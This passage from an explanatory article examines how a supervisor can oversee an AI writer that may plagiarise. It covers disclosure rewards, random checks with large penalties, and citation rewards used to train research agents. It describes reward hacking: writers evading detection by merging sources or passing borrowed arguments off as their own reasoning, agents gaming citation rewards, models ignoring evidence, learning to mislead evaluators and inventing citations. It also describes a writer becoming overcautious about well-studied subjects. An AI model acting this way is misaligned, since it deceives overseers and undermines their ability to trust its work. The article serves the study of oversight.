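Christiano also considered using separate gradients, so that B alone would train the writer's essays and Info alone would train its reports. If the writer has copied an essay, its report then scores 1 for naming the source and 0 for hiding it, and the resulting drop in B no longer affects the report's reward. Since the report will expose any copying, an original essay scores 0.8 and a copy scores 0.3, so training favors original work.

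But a report can't name a source that the writer can't identify, so a copy of such a source scores 0.9 again. Training on B would therefore favour copying from those sources, including many that the writer absorbed in training. The two gradients are also hard to separate in a language model, because it uses the same parameters to write the essay and the report.

Taylor and colleagues leave open how to train a system for both goals. They also point out that nobody knows what form the report should take in general. A list of works is enough for plagiarism, but it wouldn't reveal a message hidden in a picture, and a supervisor can't design a report for an offence nobody has thought of.

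### Rewarding only what the supervisor didn't know

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders suggested a different way to stop disclosure from competing with good work. He posted the idea on the forum LessWrong as William_S in May 2017. In his scheme, the supervisor scores each essay before reading the accompanying report, using everything it learned from earlier reports. It then rewards the new report only for information that the supervisor could not already have worked out.

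In the example above with λ = 1, suppose the writer translates essays from an obscure Portuguese journal. The first time, the supervisor suspects nothing and gives the essay 0.9. The report explains where the essay came from and earns another 1, for a total of 1.9. The supervisor then adds the journal to its searches. The next essay from the journal scores 0.3, and its report earns nothing because the supervisor already knows about the journal. An original essay scores at least 0.8, so the writer no longer has a reason to use the journal.

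Saunders treats each essay as a separate episode in training, so the writer gains nothing by giving up reward on one essay to earn more on a later one. This removes the writer's incentive to keep the trick secret so that it can use it again.

The method works only if an explanation helps the supervisor with more than one essay. A report that names a single essay prevents only copies of that essay, while one that describes the writer's habit of translating from the journal covers every article in it. The supervisor could also check a trace of the writer's computation for signs of a known trick.

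Saunders acknowledged that such a writer would be much harder to train, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once. A writer may also learn a trick some time before it can explain the trick well enough for the supervisor to detect it. If a trick has no explanation that generalizes, the method doesn't help at all.

The last two caveats matter a lot for copying. Huang and colleagues' models needed extra training to name the sources of reworded facts, so an AI writer may well copy from memory long before it can say where the material came from. If it copies from thousands of unrelated essays, the supervisor may have to learn about them one at a time.

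### Random checks and large penalties

In Saunders's other proposal, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, the supervisor compares each essay with a few books chosen at random from the library, and the writer doesn't have to disclose anything. The supervisor will rarely pick a book the essay copied from, so it imposes a very large penalty when it does. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

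Let p be the probability that the check catches a copied essay, R the reward for a copy that it misses, H the reward for honest work, and K the penalty. A copied essay earns (1 − p)·R − p·K on average. This is less than H if

K > [(1 − p)·R − H] / p.

Suppose the library holds 10,000 books, the supervisor checks 10 of them, and the writer copied from one. Then p, the chance of catching the copy, is 0.001. If an undetected copy earns 1 and honest work earns 0.6, the penalty must exceed (0.999 − 0.6)/0.001 = 399 for honest work to earn more on average. If the supervisor has time for only one book, the penalty must exceed 3,999. Saunders sets a stricter standard, under which copying must earn less than zero on average. With ten books checked, that requires a penalty above 999.

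The writer can make detection much less likely by combining sources. If it merges two books and the supervisor needs both to recognize the copying, the chance that both are among the ten is about 1 in 1.1 million, and the penalty has to exceed 444,000. If the source isn't in the library at all, p is zero and no penalty is large enough.

A better search lowers the required penalty, which falls to zero when p reaches 0.4. A copied essay then earns 1 only 60 per cent of the time, so its average reward is no higher than that of honest work. A supervisor who finds the source in more than 40 per cent of copied essays therefore only has to withhold the reward when a copy is detected. Very large penalties are needed only when the supervisor has almost no chance of finding the source.

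Large penalties also make false accusations more harmful. Suppose the check wrongly accuses 0.1 per cent of honest essays, a low rate for a text search. With a penalty of 399, honest work earns 0.999 × 0.6 − 0.001 × 399, or about 0.2 on average instead of 0.6. If the check makes the same mistake with copied essays, their average reward also falls to about 0.2, so copying still has no advantage. But the writer would now do better with anything that is sure to earn 0.3, such as a dull summary that nobody could mistake for a copy. With the stricter penalty of 999, honest work would earn about −0.4. A person should therefore confirm each accusation before the penalty applies. This is practical because the check would wrongly accuse only about one in a thousand honest essays.

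### The oracle model

Christiano also described a mathematical model of the plagiarism problem, in which the library is replaced by an *oracle*, a function that the writer and the supervisor can both query but not look inside. In a simple case, the writer is supposed to produce a string of its own. It can cheat by picking an input of n binary digits, sending it to the oracle, and presenting the oracle's answer as its own work. This takes the writer one query, but the supervisor may have to try 2ⁿ inputs to find the one the writer used.

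Under Saunders's rule, the supervisor tries one random input and punishes the writer if the oracle's answer matches the writer's string. In theory, a large enough penalty makes cheating unprofitable for any n. With n = 20, the chance of picking the right input is about one in a million, so if the rewards are the same as before, the penalty has to exceed about 419,000. With n = 100, it has to exceed 5 × 10²⁹. If the strings are long, the rule almost never punishes an honest writer, because an honest string is very unlikely to match an answer from the oracle.

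### Learning from penalties that almost never happen

The rule works only if the writer knows the average penalty per copied essay. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic pointed out that a system trained with rewards learns this only from the rewards it receives, so the very large penalties have to occur during training. When p is 0.001, a writer that copies 500 essays still has a 61 per cent chance of never being penalised.

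The critic also estimated how much experience the writer needs. Learning the average reward of an action to within ε takes about Var/ε² examples, where Var is the variance of the reward. Copying in the library earns 1 almost every time and −399 one time in a thousand, which gives a variance of about 160. Learning the average to within 0.1 therefore takes about 16,000 copied essays. In the oracle model with n = 20, it takes about 17 million attempts at cheating.

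Some training methods also remove the effect of a larger penalty. Many research agents are trained with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the writer answers the same question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the writer submits eight copied essays, and the supervisor catches one and gives the other seven the same reward. The caught essay gets an adjusted reward of −2.65 whether the penalty is 4 or 399. To use Saunders's rule, a developer would have to change how the algorithm adjusts rewards.

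The proposal's defender replied that a sufficiently intelligent writer would never need to experience a penalty, because it could understand how the supervisor sets rewards and calculate the average reward. The critic objected that this assumes the writer already cares about the reward it calculates, whereas training has to create whatever the writer cares about. The objection still seems right for today's language models. A model can read a description of the penalty, but if the penalty almost never occurs, training will keep reinforcing copying that escapes the penalty.

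The defender also suggested showing the writer ready-made examples of plagiarism with their penalties. That solves the problem of rarity, but the writer might learn only that those particular methods are penalized, and the supervisor most needs protection from methods nobody has thought of. The defender also proposed letting the writer ask during training whether a particular set of books would expose a particular essay, but had no exact design for this and hoped to try it in a toy model.

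Finally, a much more capable supervisor could raise p, the chance of detection, by watching which books the writer opens or by reading its memory. The critic said the proposal would then be mostly the same as Christiano's original one, but conceded that a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection is easier to achieve than 90 per cent.

### Avoiding well-studied subjects

A writer that did understand the penalty might become too cautious. Saunders imagines one that can analyse either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. It can't read the whole library, so it may unknowingly repeat somebody's argument. This is far more likely with Shakespeare, where several books may contain the same argument. So the writer will prefer the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable.

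If an essay on Shakespeare happens to match five of the 10,000 books, a check of ten books will find a match about 0.5 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 399 for a match, the average penalty is about 2, compared with 0.4 for an essay that matches only one book. Rewarding the writer for avoiding detection also encourages it to copy in ways that are harder to find, such as combining several sources.

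Saunders proposes adjusting the penalty to each essay's chance of detection. If the supervisor divides the penalty by five for the Shakespeare essay, each match lowers the reward by about 0.4. The writer then has a reason to reduce the risk of copying but gains nothing from making copies harder to find. The supervisor rarely knows the exact chance of detection, but Saunders argues that a low estimate still deters known copying and removes some of the excessive caution. The rule still treats a rediscovery like a copy, because the supervisor sees only that the essay and the book match.

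### Training research agents on citations

Developers have not adopted these penalties in the research agents described here, but they do use citation checks as rewards. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to write long research reports. Most of its reward came from *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good answer to each question, which a language model wrote and updated during training. Part of the reward was for citations and worked as follows:

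1. A program splits the report into claims and finds the passages cited for each.
2. A language model gives each cited claim a recall score r of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the passages support it fully, partly or not at all. It gives a precision score p of 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't.
3. A claim without a citation gets r = 0 if it needs one. If it doesn't, r is 1. In both cases p is 1.
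4. The claim's score is 2rp/(r + p), and the program averages the scores over all the claims.

A second part of the citation reward checks that each citation refers to a passage the agent really retrieved.

On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, this training raised citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 per cent and recall from 51.6 to 71.6 per cent. The model that judged these results was different from the one that had set the rewards, so the gains were not limited to the scores of the model used in training. But the training combined several rewards, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward.

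Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 training steps because it had stopped helping and was slowing the training down. They also continued the run from step 650 to step 1,300 both with and without the reward. The version with the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks and the version without it averaged 61.2, so there was no sign of further benefit. Later the agent's citations got worse, and the team switched the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. The first 650 steps may have taught the agent to cite well, and the habit may have weakened once good citations were no longer rewarded. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened without any citation reward, since both versions had already trained on it.

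The citation reward can encourage verbatim copying, because a copied sentence is certain to be supported by its source, whereas a summary may get something wrong. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of behaviour that their evolving rubrics can suppress. The model that writes the rubrics receives several of the agent's answers together, and if it detects copied passages, it can add a criterion that lowers the score of answers containing them.

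The same model would be much worse at detecting a borrowed argument, and the citation reward makes it slightly safer for the writer not to acknowledge one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reuses the reward and specifies that an uncited claim gets full marks for recall if it is a reasoning step. Suppose the writer takes the argument about the funeral dates from the little-known essay. The claim scores 0.67 if the writer cites the essay and the judge finds only partial support, but it can score 1 if the writer presents the argument as its own reasoning.

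### Linking citations to a correct answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes the citation reward depend on getting the answer right. Its training questions take several steps to answer, such as "Which film did the sister of this museum's architect direct?" A language model splits each question into single statements, such as "X designed the museum" and "Y is X's sister." To get credit for a statement, the agent has to name the people or things involved, cite pages that support the statement, and link it to the final answer through other supported statements.

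A correct answer gets a reward of 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many statements the agent has established compared with the best attempt at the same question. For example, a correct answer with half as many established statements as the best attempt gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer gets 0.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with training that rewarded only correct answers. The larger of their two agents did the following on questions that all three versions could complete:

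| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported and linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training by reward | 3.8 | 4.5 of 10.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 4.0 of 10.1 |
| Reward for correct answers and citations | 4.3 | 5.2 of 10.1 |

Rewarding only the answer made the agent cite slightly less than before and favoured shortcuts, where the agent relied on the last few clues and left the others unchecked. Average accuracy on four search benchmarks was also 2.6 to 8.0 percentage points higher with the citation reward, depending on the model's size and how much text it could process.

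The researchers also found ways agents could game the reward. When they dropped the requirement to link statements to the answer, a smaller agent learned to find people or things that fitted a single statement but had nothing to do with the answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, fell from 17.5 to 15.1 per cent. When they gave credit for citations even if the answer was wrong, accuracy fell to 13.3 per cent, lower than before the agent was trained with rewards. They also counted at most 20 cited pages per answer, so an agent couldn't raise its score by citing everything it had found.

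These safeguards depend on questions with a known, short answer. A developer can't train directly on critical essays in this way, because they have no correct answer to base the reward on. The larger agent did also improve on open-ended reports, from 39.3 to 42.0 points on one benchmark.

An answer can also be correct and supported by the evidence even if the agent didn't rely on that evidence. According to *MedAgent-R1* (2026), agents rewarded only for their final answers can learn to retrieve evidence, then ignore it and guess from memory. *MedAgent-R1* proposes a reward that also depends on whether the agent was faithful to the evidence.

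*ATTRICITE* (2026) instead rewards a small model for finding the source that an author cited. The model reads a passage from a published paper with the citation removed, then searches for the cited paper. It earns a reward only if it names that paper, and it may name only papers its search returned, so it can't invent one. This comes closer to what a supervisor needs than rewarding it for finding any page that supports the passage. But authors may cite a paper they didn't rely on, or leave out one they did, and the model would learn to repeat their choices.

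### Readers who count citations

If people's preferences set the reward, the writer learns to write text that looks well sourced to them. Search Arena (Miroyan et al., 2025) collected votes from people who compared answers from pairs of AI search systems. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. A writer trained on such votes could raise its reward by adding citations without reading the pages. Shao and colleagues used questions from Search Arena to train DR Tulu but scored the answers with rubrics and citation checks.

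Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models on human feedback could make their wrong answers more convincing. The models learned to mislead the people who evaluated them, although nobody had trained them to do so. A detector built to recognize deliberately misleading answers did not generalize to these unintended ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, describes the experiment as the closest precedent for his own study.

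Naboulsi asked whether invented citations arise in a similar way. He put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some of them base models and others trained further, including on preferences. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent after the further training. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so the increase wasn't only due to length.

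He then trained a scorer using only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It rated the output of the further-trained models higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations, which voters in Search Arena also favoured.

Naboulsi concludes that rewards are "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause of invented citations. If they were, he expected the further training to increase invention most on the questions where inventing was most tempting, but it did not. The models may also have invented citations just because they had learned to follow instructions and were asked for citations. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and larger current systems may invent far fewer citations. To test whether the reward is responsible, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards, for example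 one based on the number of citations and one based on opening each citation to check it.
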